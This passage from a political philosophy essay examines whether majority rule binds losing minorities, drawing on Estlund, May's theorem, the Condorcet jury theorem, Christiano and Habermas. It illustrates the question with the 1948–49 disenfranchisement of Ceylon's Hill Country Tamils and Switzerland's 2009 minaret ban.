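He mostly assumes, rather than argues, that a coin toss would give citizens little reason to obey a law and officials little right to enforce it. A strict proceduralist could deny this, but would then have to accept that a coin toss could rightfully have closed the worshippers' temples.

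### What fairness leaves out

Estlund's challenge depends on a narrow definition of fairness. In his sense, a procedure is fully fair if its result would stay the same even if the people involved had a different race, wealth, opinions or any other feature. A coin toss meets this definition, but majority rule doesn't, because its result changes when enough people change their minds. Anyone who prefers voting to coin tosses therefore cares about something besides fairness, namely that people's opinions should affect the result.

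An obvious objection is that the definition is too narrow, because treating people fairly includes listening to them. Estlund does not oppose listening to people, but he criticizes some defenders of majority rule for presenting it as a way to settle disputes without taking a side on what a good result would be. By requiring results to follow votes, they do take a side, though a mild one.

Estlund thinks fairness becomes important only when people can't agree on another way to decide. Suppose a group of hikers must decide whether to cross an island. If everyone knows the far side is worth seeing, they simply go. If they disagree but all trust a local guide, they ask her. With no guide, they might send scouts ahead and decide when the scouts return. Only if they can't agree on any of these do they need a procedure whose only merit is that it treats everyone alike. On Waldron's argument from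 disagreement, citizens are in roughly this last position on questions of rights. Estlund thinks they can usually still agree that talking first is better than guessing.

Unlike a coin toss, the lottery that Estlund calls Queen for a Day responds to voters' opinions. After a full public debate, an official picks one voter at random to make the decision. In the temple vote, the law would have had a 54% chance of passing, equal to its share of the ballots, whereas under majority rule it was certain to pass. A minority that makes up a tenth of the voters and always faces a united majority would win about one decision in ten, but none under majority rule.

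Estlund admits he has no decisive objection to this lottery. Ancient Athens and Renaissance Florence chose some decision makers by lot, and people have often regarded that as democratic. He prefers voting only if it makes better decisions, and he isn't sure that it does. A few evil voters can't win a majority vote but might win the draw, and the same is true of a few unusually wise ones.

### May's theorem

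The best-known mathematical argument for majority rule comes from Kenneth May, an American mathematician, who published it in 1952. He considered a group choosing between two options, A and B, in which each person votes for one or abstains, and set four conditions on the rule for counting the ballots:

1. The rule gives a result, either a winner or a tie, for every possible set of ballots.
2. If two voters swap ballots, the result stays the same.
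3. If every A voter switches to B and every B voter to A, the result reverses.
4. If A is tied or winning and one voter moves towards A while nobody else changes, A wins.

May proved that simple majority rule meets all four conditions and that no other rule does. The temple vote shows why. Suppose 400,000 people vote to close the temples and 400,000 vote to keep them open. By the third condition, if everyone switched sides, the result would have to reverse. But the totals would still be 400,000 each, and by the second condition only the totals matter, so the result would also have to stay the same. Only a tie satisfies both conditions. Now suppose one opponent of the law changes her mind. By the fourth condition the law passes, and it still passes after another 31,999 people follow her and the totals reach 432,000 to 368,000.

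A king fails the second condition because his ballot counts for more than anyone else's. A coin toss treats all voters alike and both options alike, but it fails the fourth condition because no ballot affects it. So May's conditions exclude the coin, but only because they require results to follow votes, a value that Estlund says goes beyond fairness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects May's defence of majority rule with the view that decisions are legitimate if preferences are counted fairly. The theorem doesn't establish that view. It applies equally to the stamp vote and the temple vote, because it doesn't depend on what A and B are. Its third condition also excludes special protection for worship, such as a two-thirds requirement for closing temples, because that makes one option harder to choose than the other. Someone who thinks it should be harder to close a temple than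 to leave it open has no reason to accept that condition for this vote. The theorem also takes the two options as given. If parliament never offers a third choice, such as more fire exits, voters can be left choosing between two bad laws even when their votes are counted perfectly.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

If votes matter because they help a group find good answers, it matters how good voters are at finding them. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem, which shows how a majority can be more reliable than its individual members. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, and each of three voters independently has a 0.6 chance of getting it right. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648,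 compared with 0.6 for a single voter. With 101 such voters, the probability is about 0.98.

By the same arithmetic, adding voters makes the majority less reliable when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter has a 0.4 chance of being right, the majority in a group of three is right with probability 0.352, and the majority in a group of 101 with probability about 0.02.

| Each voter's chance of being right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 10,001 |
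|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.98 | almost 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.515 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 0.49 | 0.485 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 0.40 | 0.352 | 0.02 | almost 0 |

So the theorem supports majority rule only if voters are, on average, more likely to be right than a coin toss. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, explains that voters can easily do worse because, unlike coin tosses, their opinions tend to be systematic, and a person with a bad system of beliefs can be wrong about everything it covers. He would not be surprised if voters in a racist or sexist society did worse than a coin toss on questions of race or sex. In the temple vote, if the right answer was to leave the temples open, 46% of voters chose it, which is slightly worse than a coin toss.

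When voters are prejudiced, a larger electorate is more likely to decide wrongly. If 800,000 voters each have a 0.49 chance of being right about a minority's rights, the majority is practically certain to be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time. Anyone who defends majority rule by the jury theorem must therefore either give up majority rule on the questions where minorities are most in danger or show that voters aren't prejudiced on those questions.

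The theorem also assumes that voters are independent, meaning that whether one voter is right makes no difference to the probability that another is. If all 101 voters copy the same preacher, and he is right 60% of the time, then the majority is right 60% of the time, not 98%. This can happen even without copying, because people who grew up in the same town and read the same newspaper may make up their own minds and still vote the same way every time. Estlund notes that some influence is harmless if voters are skilled enough at judging when to follow a commentator. But nobody has a good estimate of how far real electorates depart from independence.

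Elections often start with more than two options, which makes the results less impressive. Estlund reports a calculation for three options in which each voter has a 0.34 chance of choosing the best one and a 0.33 chance of choosing each of the others. With 1,001 voters, the best option comes first with probability 0.489.

He also uses the old story of the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. Asked whether the animal is an elephant, each man sensibly answers no, because he knows only that he is touching something like a rope or a wall, which could belong to dozens of animals. The majority is wrong because its members reason from such limited evidence, whereas a coin would be right half the time. The men might work out what the animal is if they could talk to each other, but the jury theorem does not account for discussion.

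### Epistemic proceduralism

Estlund therefore doesn't rely on the jury theorem. He also thinks it would give the wrong kind of reason to obey. If majorities were almost always right, a worshipper who lost the temple vote would have to conclude that her temple really ought to close. Jean-Jacques Rousseau accepted something like this. He held that a properly conducted vote reveals the common good, so a voter on the losing side learns she was mistaken.

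Estlund doubts that anyone should hand over their moral judgement in this way. He imagines a pack of 1,000 cards, each with a moral statement on it, of which 999 are true. You cut the pack and find the statement that doctors may sometimes help patients to die. You know the statement is almost certainly true, but you have learned nothing about why, and Estlund thinks you could reasonably decline to adopt it. He admits he finds the case puzzling.

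David Estlund's theory, epistemic proceduralism, is modelled on jury trials. If a jury convicts a man after a proper trial and the jailer privately believes he is innocent, most people think the jailer should still not free him. If the jury acquits him, his neighbours have no right to punish him themselves, however sure they are of his guilt. The verdict binds the jailer and the neighbours even if it is wrong, and they can go on thinking it wrong. But it binds them partly because trials, with their evidence and cross-examination, are much better than guesswork at reaching the right verdict. If the court decided by coin toss, the jailer would have little reason to respect its verdicts.

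Estlund thinks laws work in the same way. A law binds citizens because it comes from a procedure that does better than chance at reaching just decisions, even when the law itself is mistaken. To keep the theory democratic and exclude rule by experts, he adds two requirements. People with any reasonable point of view must be able to accept that the procedure does better than chance, and no other procedure they could all accept can do better. He argues that knowing best does not by itself entitle someone to rule ("You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"), and even if some people do know best, citizens can reasonably disagree about who they are.

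Even if a procedure does better than chance, something must still explain why people are obliged to obey it. Estlund argues that citizens would do wrong if they refused to consent to such a system when asked, and that nobody can escape a duty by wrongly refusing it. He concedes that this doesn't hold everywhere. If you wrongly refuse to lend me your car, I still may not take it. But he thinks it holds for authority, which gives people duties without yet interfering with their bodies or property. This argument is one of the weaker parts of his theory. John Simmons, who holds that only actual consent can make a state legitimate, would say that a duty to consent shows at most that the system is a good one.

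The procedure's accuracy has to come from discussion, which the blind men lacked. Estlund lists conditions that might make discussion good enough. Every adult may take part, and participants have varied life experiences and are healthy and safe enough to spend time on politics. They address a shared idea of justice and judge arguments without regard to who makes them. The temple campaign fails at least one of these conditions, because its supporters argued about whose god was real, which is not a question about any idea of justice the worshippers share.

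That doesn't settle the matter against the law, since Estlund asks how well the whole political system performs, not how well it did on one occasion. But suppose a country gets 90 laws in 100 right, and the ten bad ones all concern the same minority. Although its system does far better than a coin overall, a coin would do better on the laws that affect the minority most. Members of the minority could use Estlund's own requirement to ask why any reasonable person in their position should accept that the system is good at reaching justice.

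### Laws too unjust to bind

Estlund holds that some laws are so unjust that they bind no one, however good the procedure. For example, a majority that takes the vote away from a minority crosses an internal limit. Only an external moral limit can exclude a law that punishes criminals by boiling them in oil, because democracy could carry on with such a punishment. Estlund sees no reason to believe that a proper procedure would never produce such a law, since voters can hold any views at all.

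Estlund doesn't try to say where the limits lie, because he thinks that would take a complete moral theory. Some laws between a slightly unfair tax and boiling people in oil justify civil disobedience, but he doesn't draw exact boundaries around those either. The temple law is less monstrous than boiling people in oil and doesn't take away the minority's votes, but it does far more harm than a slightly unfair tax. Someone who accepts everything Estlund says about procedure could still place the temple law on either side of the limits.

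His theory is procedural about ordinary bad laws and substantive about the worst ones. It also needs a standard of justice independent of the procedure, because otherwise "better than chance" would be meaningless.

### Fairness as being consulted

The legal philosopher Andrei Marmor defends a larger role for fairness. In *Authority, Equality and Democracy* (2005), he describes a father who books a skiing holiday for himself and his teenage daughter. It is a good choice, made with her interests in mind, and she will enjoy it, but she has a legitimate complaint because he didn't ask her. Marmor concludes that legitimacy depends on a fair procedure as well as a sound decision, though he allows that it would normally be irrational to ignore a sound decision only because the procedure was unfair.

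Sarah's complaint would be just as good if George had tossed a coin between skiing and the beach, because she wanted to be asked. Marmor's conception of fairness therefore includes being consulted, which Estlund's leaves out, so it can explain why a coin toss would not be fair.

The drawback of this answer is that Marmor has to explain why people are entitled to a say. He argues that they have a right to shape their own lives, and that political decisions affect everyone's life. People differ in how well they reason, but he thinks that as citizens they should hold this right equally, and so should have equal votes. He says this right includes the freedom to decide what kind of life to lead and what to value in it. Closing a temple directly interferes with that freedom. As in Cohen's argument about Sunday worship, the reason for giving the worshipper a vote is also a reason for leaving her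 temple open.

### Equal standing

Daniel Viehoff and Niko Kolodny defend democracy for the relationships it makes possible among citizens. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view, only democracy secures a kind of equality in which no citizen is subordinate to the decisions of others. Thomas Christiano's account of public equality is similar. Under rule by experts, however wise, some people give orders and others take them. Equal votes remove that ranking, since nobody's will counts for more than anyone else's.

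This is a strong reply to rule by experts or kings, but a weaker one to rule by coin toss, because a coin has no will and no rank above anyone. Suppose each citizen writes a law on a slip of paper and an official draws one slip from a jar. The woman whose slip is drawn doesn't rule over the others, because her law was chosen only by luck. A defender of voting can answer that in practice somebody has to decide the options for a coin toss, and that person will have power over the rest. The jar avoids this difficulty because every citizen writes an option. The natural objection to the jar is about its results, namely that it would produce terrible laws.

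Viehoff and Kolodny's reply brings in a value besides fairness, but that value concerns how citizens relate to one another, so it does not follow that they rely on results. A value can explain why a procedure matters without being a standard for what the procedure produces. People value an apology because it shows respect, even if it changes nothing afterwards. In the same way, an equal vote can matter because it is part of living together as equals, whether or not it leads to good laws.

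It is harder to say whether laws can also subordinate people. If only the distribution of power counts, the temple law subordinates no one, since the worshippers had an equal vote. But a worshipper can restate the argument from rights as a complaint about rank, because her neighbours have put their judgement of her religion above her own. If Viehoff and Kolodny accept her complaint, they need to consider what the law does as well as how people made it.

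### Fair inquiry

Fabienne Peter agrees with Estlund that a good procedure involves reasoning as well as counting votes. In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* (2008) she argues that a decision is legitimate if it comes from a process that is fair both politically, in how people share power, and epistemically, in how they treat one another as sources of knowledge. She rejects any standard for good outcomes that is independent of the procedure. Reasonable people hold different values, and she thinks democratic decision-making has a constructive role that theories focused on results neglect.

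In practice, this means asking who took part in the discussion and how thoroughly they criticised one another's claims. A coin toss fails because it involves no inquiry. The temple campaign may fail too. If voters dismissed everything the worshippers said about their own religion because it came from worshippers, the procedure was unfair to them as sources of knowledge, and Peter can object to the law on that ground without judging its content.

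Estlund would likely ask why inquiry matters so much if it doesn't lead to better answers. He gives the example of a school committee planning a dance. Weighing the reasons for and against each plan may be good for the students, even if their decisions never improve. But this is a modest good, and he doubts that it could make laws bind a whole society. If criticism is valuable because it exposes mistakes, there must be some standard outside the procedure for recognising them. Peter can reply that citizens work out what counts as a mistake while they argue, and that there is no further standard.

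That answer avoids substantive standards, but it protects worship only indirectly. If the voters listened carefully to the worshippers, tested every claim on both sides, and then closed the temples anyway, Peter would have to call the law legitimate unless the closure itself damaged fair inquiry. It could do so, for instance, by making it harder for people whose religion the state has condemned to get a hearing afterwards. She could use that argument to protect the temples, but only as far as they help people to be heard, and people don't pray in them for that reason.

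## Ceylon, 1948 to 1949: a parliament shuts a minority out of the vote

A procedural theorist can find fault with a law much more easily when a majority takes away a minority's votes than when it closes the minority's temples, which leaves its members able to vote. Within two years of independence in February 1948, the parliament of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, took the vote from most of the Tamil workers on the island's plantations.

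The workers' families came from south India between 1837 and 1939 to work on British coffee, tea and rubber plantations. Mohammed, Razick and colleagues (2019), in *Hill Country Tamils of Sri Lanka*, write that members of the community usually call themselves Malaiyaha, or Hill Country, Tamils. They are distinct from the Sri Lankan Tamils, whose ancestors settled on the island many centuries earlier. By 1946 there were about 780,000 Hill Country Tamils, nearly 12% of the population.

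### The workers' votes before independence

Britain introduced universal suffrage in 1931, but plantation workers had to show that Ceylon was their permanent home or that they had lived there for five years. The island's Sinhalese majority feared losing seats in the hills around Kandy, where most of the tea estates were. De Silva Wijeyeratne explains in *Citizenship Law, Nationalism and the Theft of Enjoyment* that the colony's Legislative Council accepted universal suffrage only after London had restricted the workers' right to vote.

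Devaraj, a former minister from the plantation workers' main party, reports in *Tamils of Recent Indian Origin and Citizenship* (2012) that about 100,000 Hill Country Tamils registered to vote in 1931, and 225,000 in 1940. For the 1941 register, officials began to require a personal interview with each estate worker. Many workers never heard about the interviews, and registration fell to 168,000. The 1947 election used that shortened register.

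Even so, the workers elected seven or eight members of their own to the 101-seat house. The constitution's framers had expected about 12. Devaraj also credits their votes for the 14 seats that left-wing parties won. The new prime minister, D.S. Senanayake, led a conservative government that wanted neither a stronger left nor fewer Sinhalese members from the hills.

Devaraj grants that the Sinhalese leaders had some reason to worry, because a people can fairly object to losing its representation in a region where it has always lived. But he points out that two-member districts would have let both communities win seats.

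### The laws of 1948 and 1949

Nobody was a citizen of Ceylon at independence, when the only legal status was that of British subject (Ganeshathasan and Welikala, *Report on Citizenship Law*, 2017). Parliament created Ceylonese citizenship in the Citizenship Act of 1948. A person born on the island before 15 November 1948 was a citizen by descent if his father was born there, or if his paternal grandfather and that grandfather's father both were. A person born later needed a father who was already a citizen. So a tea picker born on the island to a man from Madras was not a citizen, and neither was any child she had after that date with a man in the same position. Their older children were citizens, because their father was born on the island.

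The Act named no community, but it was much harder on Indian Tamils than on others. Official registration of births had begun only in 1875, so hardly anyone could document a great-grandfather's birthplace. De Silva Wijeyeratne quotes G.R. Motha, a member for the workers' party, who told parliament that officials would ask a man with the Tamil name Rajaratnam where his father was born, but probably not a man with the Sinhalese name Rajakaruna. The bill passed its second reading by 58 votes to 35, according to an opinion article in the Colombo Telegraph that cites the parliamentary record.

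In 1949 parliament offered Indian and Pakistani residents another way to become citizens. Applicants needed a lawful livelihood and uninterrupted residence in Ceylon before 1946, for seven years if married or ten if single. They had two years to apply. The workers' party boycotted the scheme for its first months because it thought the citizenship laws unjust. The forms were in English, which few plantation workers could read.

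Families still sent in 237,034 applications covering 824,430 people. By November 1964 officials had registered 134,188 people under this law, about one in six. Devaraj describes a man whose application failed because he signed it "Sandanam" and later signed as "K. Sandanam". The Supreme Court repeatedly found that the commissioners were conducting unfair inquiries, but few daily wage earners could afford to appeal. Devaraj also recalls that S.W.R.D. Bandaranaike, who had been in Senanayake's government, told parliament that Senanayake meant to register only 50,000 people.

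Another law in 1949 restricted the vote to citizens. Ganeshathasan and Welikala report that, in the districts where most Hill Country Tamils lived, the number of them registered to vote fell from 162,212 in 1947 to 73,740 after the register was revised in 1950, and to 3,191 after the 1951 revision. The governing party won 54 of the 95 elected seats in 1952, up from 42 at the previous election, though public mourning for Senanayake, who had died that March, also helped it.

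### The case before the Privy Council

Section 29(2) of Ceylon's constitution barred parliament from placing restrictions on the members of any community that it did not place on others. Kodakan Pillai, an Indian-born resident who had been on the 1949 electoral register, relied on this section when an official refused to keep him on the next register. A revising officer agreed, finding that the citizenship and election laws were part of a plan to reduce the Indian community's electoral power. The Supreme Court of Ceylon overruled the officer, and Pillai appealed to the Privy Council in London, then the island's highest court.

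The challenger lost in the Privy Council in *Kodakan Pillai v. Mudanayake* (1953). The judges agreed that a legislature may not do indirectly what the constitution forbids it to do directly, but they required him to prove that parliament had planned to do so. They read the 1949 registration scheme as evidence that parliament did not mean to exclude Tamils with a sufficient connection to the island. They also called it "a perfectly natural and legitimate function" of a legislature to decide who its nationals are. They reasoned that tests of birth or residence might exclude more immigrants than other people, but that a community is held together by race or religion, not by its habit of migrating.

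That last step is weak. Hill Country Tamils were distinct from the island's other Tamils because their families had migrated recently, so a test of the father's birthplace picked them out almost as well as a test of race would have. The judges also relied on what the text of the 1949 scheme offered, while officials were still rejecting applications. The judges had little evidence of these rejections, partly because Pillai's lawyer had withdrawn his request to submit more.

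### Fifty years of repair

The excluded workers could not use elections to regain the vote, so their future depended on agreements made by others. According to *Status and situation of Plantation Tamils (January 1999-September 1999)*, Ceylon and India agreed in 1964 that Ceylon would give citizenship to 300,000 of an estimated 975,000 people and send 525,000 to India, leaving 150,000 for later talks. Most of those chosen for India did not want to go.

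In 1986 and 1988, Sri Lanka's parliament passed laws granting citizenship more widely. The first followed a prayer campaign and strikes on the plantations, and the second came just before elections in which the governing party needed the support of Indian Tamil leaders. Many Sinhalese had also come to see the stateless Tamils as a pretext for India to intervene in the island's civil war. In 2003 parliament voted unanimously to offer citizenship to everyone of Indian origin who had lived in the country since October 1964, and to their descendants.

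Published counts of the people still stateless by then vary widely. *Statelessness in Sri Lanka*, by the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), estimates 300,000, while Mohammed and colleagues say the 2003 law gave citizenship to just over 90,000. They also find that the community remains among the poorest and most marginal in the country, so restoring its legal status did not undo the effects of losing it.

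### Why procedural theorists can object

The usual procedural answer to someone who loses a vote, that she had an equal say and can try again, was false on both counts for a tea picker in 1952. Opponents of the temple law in the imagined vote needed to win over 32,001 people, but the plantation workers had lost the votes that would have made them count in such a campaign.

The workers' own members of parliament spoke and voted on the 1948 bill, so Waldron's reply to the worshipper, that the temples were still open on the day of the vote, seems to apply here too. A strict proceduralist could say that the laws of 1948 and 1949 were legitimate when parliament passed them, and that only the laws passed after 1952, by a parliament elected without the workers, lacked legitimacy. On this view the workers could reject even a harmless tax passed by the later parliament, but would have to accept the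 laws that had stopped them from voting for it.

The exclusion is better understood as crossing a limit internal to majority rule, because it ended the equal standing on which the majority's claim to obedience rested.

### Rights that belong to the process

In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the American constitutional scholar John Hart Ely gave an influential account of which other rights the same argument can protect. He held that judges should leave choices of value to elected representatives and protect the process by which voters choose them. He thought judges should step in in two situations, both of which arose in Ceylon: when the people in power block the routes by which others could replace them, and when a majority's hostility to a minority keeps the minority's interests from getting a fair hearing.

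Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, argued in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) that some rights are part of what democracy means. A country that jails people for criticising the government before an election has not held a democratic election, even if it counts the votes honestly. On this view, majority rule and the right to criticise cannot conflict, because a majority that suppresses its critics is no longer using the democratic process.

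Both arguments are strongest for the vote and political speech, and weaker for freedoms less closely related to them. A fair election rarely depends on anyone publishing poems or physics papers. Cohen finds it puzzling that Ely nevertheless treated free speech as procedural and religious freedom as a substantive value important to the framers of the US constitution. Cohen adds that, on Ely's account, an amendment making Christianity the official religion would be constitutionally valid.

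People who cannot follow a public debate have little influence on it, so schooling affects political influence even though it is not part of an election. Cohen quotes a 1993 ruling by the highest court of Massachusetts that the state must educate all its children, rich and poor, partly so that they can take part as free citizens. This argument supports teaching reading and history more strongly than teaching music. In Ceylon, a worker who couldn't read English needed help even to apply for the citizenship on which her vote depended.

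Dahl thought elections could go on without fair trials, so he based the right to a fair trial on a wider principle, that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration. Ceylon's case suggests that elections and fair procedures are more closely connected than he thought. The commissioners' inquiries decided who got onto the register, and their unfairness took away votes as effectively as a ban would have. A government that can convict its opponents on false charges can also take away their votes.

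Worship and private life are the furthest from the democratic process. Dahl left it unclear whether his principle covered religious freedom and privacy. Ely's concern with hostility to minorities could count against the temple law, since the voters who supported it despised the minority's religion, but it would not obviously count against a law that closed every place of worship in the country.

### Christiano's public equality

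Thomas Christiano extends the limits further in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He starts from the claim that a just society advances everyone's interests equally, and that its members must be able to see that it does. People disagree about what equal treatment requires, and they tend to favour answers that suit their own interests and experience. If some people decide for the rest, the rest have good reason to suspect that their interests count for less. To settle these disagreements in a way that everyone can see treats them as equals, a society must give everyone an equal say.

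Democratic authority therefore comes from public equality, and it ends where an assembly publicly denies that equality. The clearest case is taking the vote away from a group. Christiano argues that an assembly also exceeds its authority when it suppresses a group's core liberties, including freedom of conscience and association, because these liberties protect interests so basic that nobody would lose them if everyone's interests counted equally. He adds that an assembly must not let people fall below an economic minimum.

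His account leads to a better verdict on Ceylon than the courts reached, because he asks how the laws treated the workers and not just whether their wording was neutral. Motha's two names illustrate the difference, since anyone could see that Rajaratnam would have to prove he belonged and Rajakaruna would not.

But Christiano confines the limits to clear violations, since otherwise every losing side could claim that the majority had treated it as inferior. People can dispute whether a violation is clear, as the judges in London did. His argument also works less well against a law that burdens everyone alike. He can condemn a ban on all worship as unequal, because it burdens believers far more than atheists. He would find it harder to condemn a permanent nightly curfew on the whole population, although anyone who values liberty for its own sake would object to it.

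The further the argument moves from voting, the more it depends on a judgement about which interests are basic. A supporter of the temple law who denies that the worshippers' interest in their temples is basic will not accept Christiano's conclusion. Christiano may be right, but their disagreement is then about substance rather than procedure.

### Habermas on private and political rights

Jürgen Habermas rejects the assumption that political rights come first and private ones have to earn their place by serving them. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) he argues that each kind presupposes the other:

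1. Citizens govern themselves by making laws, and laws apply to persons who hold enforceable rights. Without private rights, nobody would have the legal standing from which to take part in lawmaking.
2. People who depend on someone else's permission for their home or livelihood cannot use political rights independently.
3. Nobody can work out what equal private rights require without hearing from the people concerned. Laws meant to protect women at work, for example, often made it harder for them to get jobs, and lawmakers needed women's own arguments to see which differences mattered.

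The plantation workers' history supports the third step in particular. Once they had no political rights, two governments could decide by quota which country they would live in. UNHCR reports that people without citizenship papers could not hold a government job, open a bank account or travel freely. One objection is that many foreign residents today have secure private rights but no vote in national elections. Habermas could answer that this security depends on other people's decisions, which the residents cannot help to change.

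Habermas derives private liberty only in general terms and leaves citizens to decide the details through lawmaking. His argument rules out abolishing private rights, but it does not settle whether freedom of worship includes having a building to worship in. Rawls replied to him in 1995 that no procedure can justify its results without relying on substantive ideas, such as the equality of the people taking part.

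| Right | Connection to the democratic process | Where theorists part |
|---|---|---|
| The vote | It is part of the procedure | Hardly at all, except over who should have it |
| Speech | Opponents cannot compete for votes without political speech | Whether art, science and private conversation have the same protection |
| Schooling | Voters need enough of it to follow and join a debate | How much is enough |
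| Fair trial | Without it, rulers can remove opponents or strip people of the vote | Dahl bases it on equal consideration, not on the needs of elections |
| Worship | Elections can go on without it | Ely treats it as a substantive value; Cohen thinks people would not agree to be bound by votes without it; Christiano bases it on public equality |
| Private life | Elections can go on without most of it | Dahl is unsure; Christiano and Habermas protect it, with disputes over its content |

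### Who the people are

All these theorists would forbid a parliament to take the vote from its own people. Senanayake's ministers could reply that they had not done so, because nobody had been a citizen of Ceylon before 1948 and parliament was deciding for the first time who belonged. The Privy Council accepted a similar argument.

The workers could answer that they had voted in 1947, but that raises the question of who should have been on the 1947 register. A vote cannot settle this. Before holding a referendum on whether Hill Country Tamils should have the vote, the organisers would have had to decide whether to let them take part, and so whether to count them as members of the people. Ivor Jennings, the British lawyer who advised Senanayake on the constitution, later made the general point that the people cannot decide anything until somebody decides who the people are.

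The decisions that led to the exclusion in Ceylon began with rulers whom hardly anyone had elected. London set the 1931 voting rules after objections from a Legislative Council that only about 200,000 people could vote for, some 12,000 of them estate Tamils. Officials used interviews to cut names from the 1941 register.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter proposed in 1942 that each people should define itself. Dahl objected that a small ruling group could then call itself the people, hold votes among its own members and count as a democracy. He argued that every adult subject to a state's laws must have a vote, except those who are only passing through and those incapable of taking part. Sinhalese leaders had long claimed that the plantation workers were only passing through, which was false for the many who had been born on the island.

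Another proposal is to give a vote to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Robert Goodin has argued that, taken seriously, this principle would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Villagers in south India had an interest in whether half a million people would arrive from Ceylon, but few would conclude that they should have voted in Ceylon's elections. Christiano's narrower test is whether people share a common world, in which nearly all their basic interests are bound up together, as those of the tea pickers and their Sinhalese neighbours were.

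Excluding families who had lived in Ceylon for generations fails both Dahl's and Christiano's tests, which rest on a view about what people are owed for living under a state's power. The tests give less guidance about a labourer who landed in 1939, the last year of recruitment. Under the 1949 rules he needed seven years' residence before 1946 if married or ten if single, so he fell short either way. A country has to draw such a line somewhere, and whoever draws it decides for people who had no vote on it.

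## Switzerland: popular votes on minarets and on citizenship applications

On 29 November 2009 Swiss voters added the sentence "The construction of minarets is prohibited" to their constitution. Minarets are the towers attached to mosques. As in the imagined vote on the temples, a free campaign and an honest count led to a restriction on one religious minority, though a much milder one. As in Ceylon, many of the people affected could not vote, because most Muslims in Switzerland were foreign citizens.

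### How the minaret ban reached the ballot

*What Is Wrong with the Swiss Minaret Ban?* (Baycan and Gianni, 2019) traces the dispute to 2005, when a Turkish cultural association in Wangen bei Olten applied to build a minaret on its community centre. Residents objected, but the Federal Supreme Court let the association build. Right-wing politicians, mainly from the Swiss People's Party, then turned to a popular initiative, which lets citizens propose a constitutional amendment without parliament's consent if they collect 100,000 signatures within 18 months. The amendment passes if it wins a majority of the voters and a majority of the cantons, the country's states. Six of the 26 cantons have half a vote each, so there are 23 cantonal votes.

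The organisers handed in 113,540 valid signatures in July 2008, and the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, opposed the proposed ban the next month. According to the Council's *Federal Council opposes building ban on minarets* (2008), a general ban would violate religious freedom, single out an Islamic symbol while leaving comparable buildings of other religions alone, override the local authorities who normally decide what people may build, and do nothing to stop extremists. Parliament also opposed the ban, by 132 votes to 51 in the lower house and 39 to 3 in the upper house.

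Neither the Federal Council nor Parliament could keep the proposed minaret ban off the ballot. Parliament may reject an initiative because of its content only if it breaks mandatory international law, the small set of rules, such as the bans on torture and genocide, that no state may set aside. The Federal Council thought the minaret ban was incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights but not with these rules. The vote therefore went ahead, although the government had told voters that the proposal would violate human rights.

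The minaret ban passed by 1,535,010 votes to 1,134,440, or 57.5% to 42.5%, on a turnout of 53.76%, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Votation no 547* (2009). The cantons voted 19.5 to 3.5 in favour, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 29. November 2009* (2010). Geneva, Vaud, Neuchâtel and the half-canton of Basel-Stadt voted no. Newspapers that count half-cantons as whole ones report this as 22 to 4.

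### The complaints, and the ban in 2026

The ban took effect on the day of the vote and left the four existing minarets standing. Opponents brought two claims to the Federal Supreme Court, which refused to consider them because Swiss law allowed no appeal against such a vote, as the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Ouardiri v. Switzerland* explains.

Hafid Ouardiri, a former spokesman of the Geneva mosque, and several Muslim organisations then complained to the European Court of Human Rights. A majority of the seven judges found both complaints inadmissible (European Court of Human Rights, *EGMR erklärt Beschwerden gegen das Minarett-Bauverbot in der Schweiz für unzulässig*, 2011). Only a victim of a violation may complain, and none of the applicants had said that they planned to build a minaret. The judges added that if an authority refused an application to build one, the Swiss courts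 could examine whether the refusal was compatible with the Convention.

The Strasbourg judges therefore did not decide whether the ban violates religious freedom or discriminates against Muslims. ECHR Blog's *Swiss Minaret Decisions* (2011) illustrates how much the rule about victims can exclude with a hypothetical Swiss vote to stop Muslims from marrying other Swiss people. Would the court reject complaints about that ban until an applicant announced wedding plans?

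A Swiss court might now be more willing to set the minaret ban aside. In a 2012 deportation case, the Federal Supreme Court indicated that it would follow the European Convention on Human Rights over a conflicting clause that voters had added to the constitution. But someone would first have to apply to build a minaret and be refused, and the ban discourages people from applying.

The minaret ban remains in the constitution in 2026. Opponents can repeal it with a popular initiative, the same procedure its supporters used. On the 2009 figures, they would need to persuade 200,286 of the people who voted for the ban to switch sides, and also to increase their cantonal votes from 3.5 to 12.

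### The case for the ban and the case against it

Supporters of the minaret ban argued that it did not affect religion. On their own page in the Swiss Federal Council's official booklet for voters, *Volksabstimmung vom 29. November 2009* (2009), the organisers wrote that the Koran never mentions minarets and that thousands of mosques have none. They called the minaret a symbol of a claim to political power and quoted the Turkish leader Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reciting a poem that compares minarets to bayonets. They said the ban would make clear to anyone who hoped to bring in Islamic law that Switzerland would not accept it.

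These reasons differ from the temple campaign's claim that the minority's god is false. A Muslim voter could also oppose a threat to the constitution, and people can examine the evidence for such a threat, which in this case was thin. Switzerland had four minarets, and none of them broadcast a call to prayer. The government wrote in the same booklet that the overwhelming majority of Muslims respected the country's laws, and that the authorities could already expel extremist preachers.

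The argument about the Koran is weaker still, because it would equally allow a ban on church towers, which the Gospels never mention.

On election night the justice minister, Eveline Widmer-Schlumpf, who had campaigned against the ban, said that the government naturally respected the decision (Widmer-Schlumpf 2009, *Federal Council press conference on the popular vote of 29 November 2009*). She said that Muslims could still build mosques and worship as before, although the ban limited the outward display of their faith. In this respect the ban differs greatly from the temple law. Someone who thinks a majority loses its authority only when it attacks the core of a basic right could consistently reject the temple law and accept the minaret ban.

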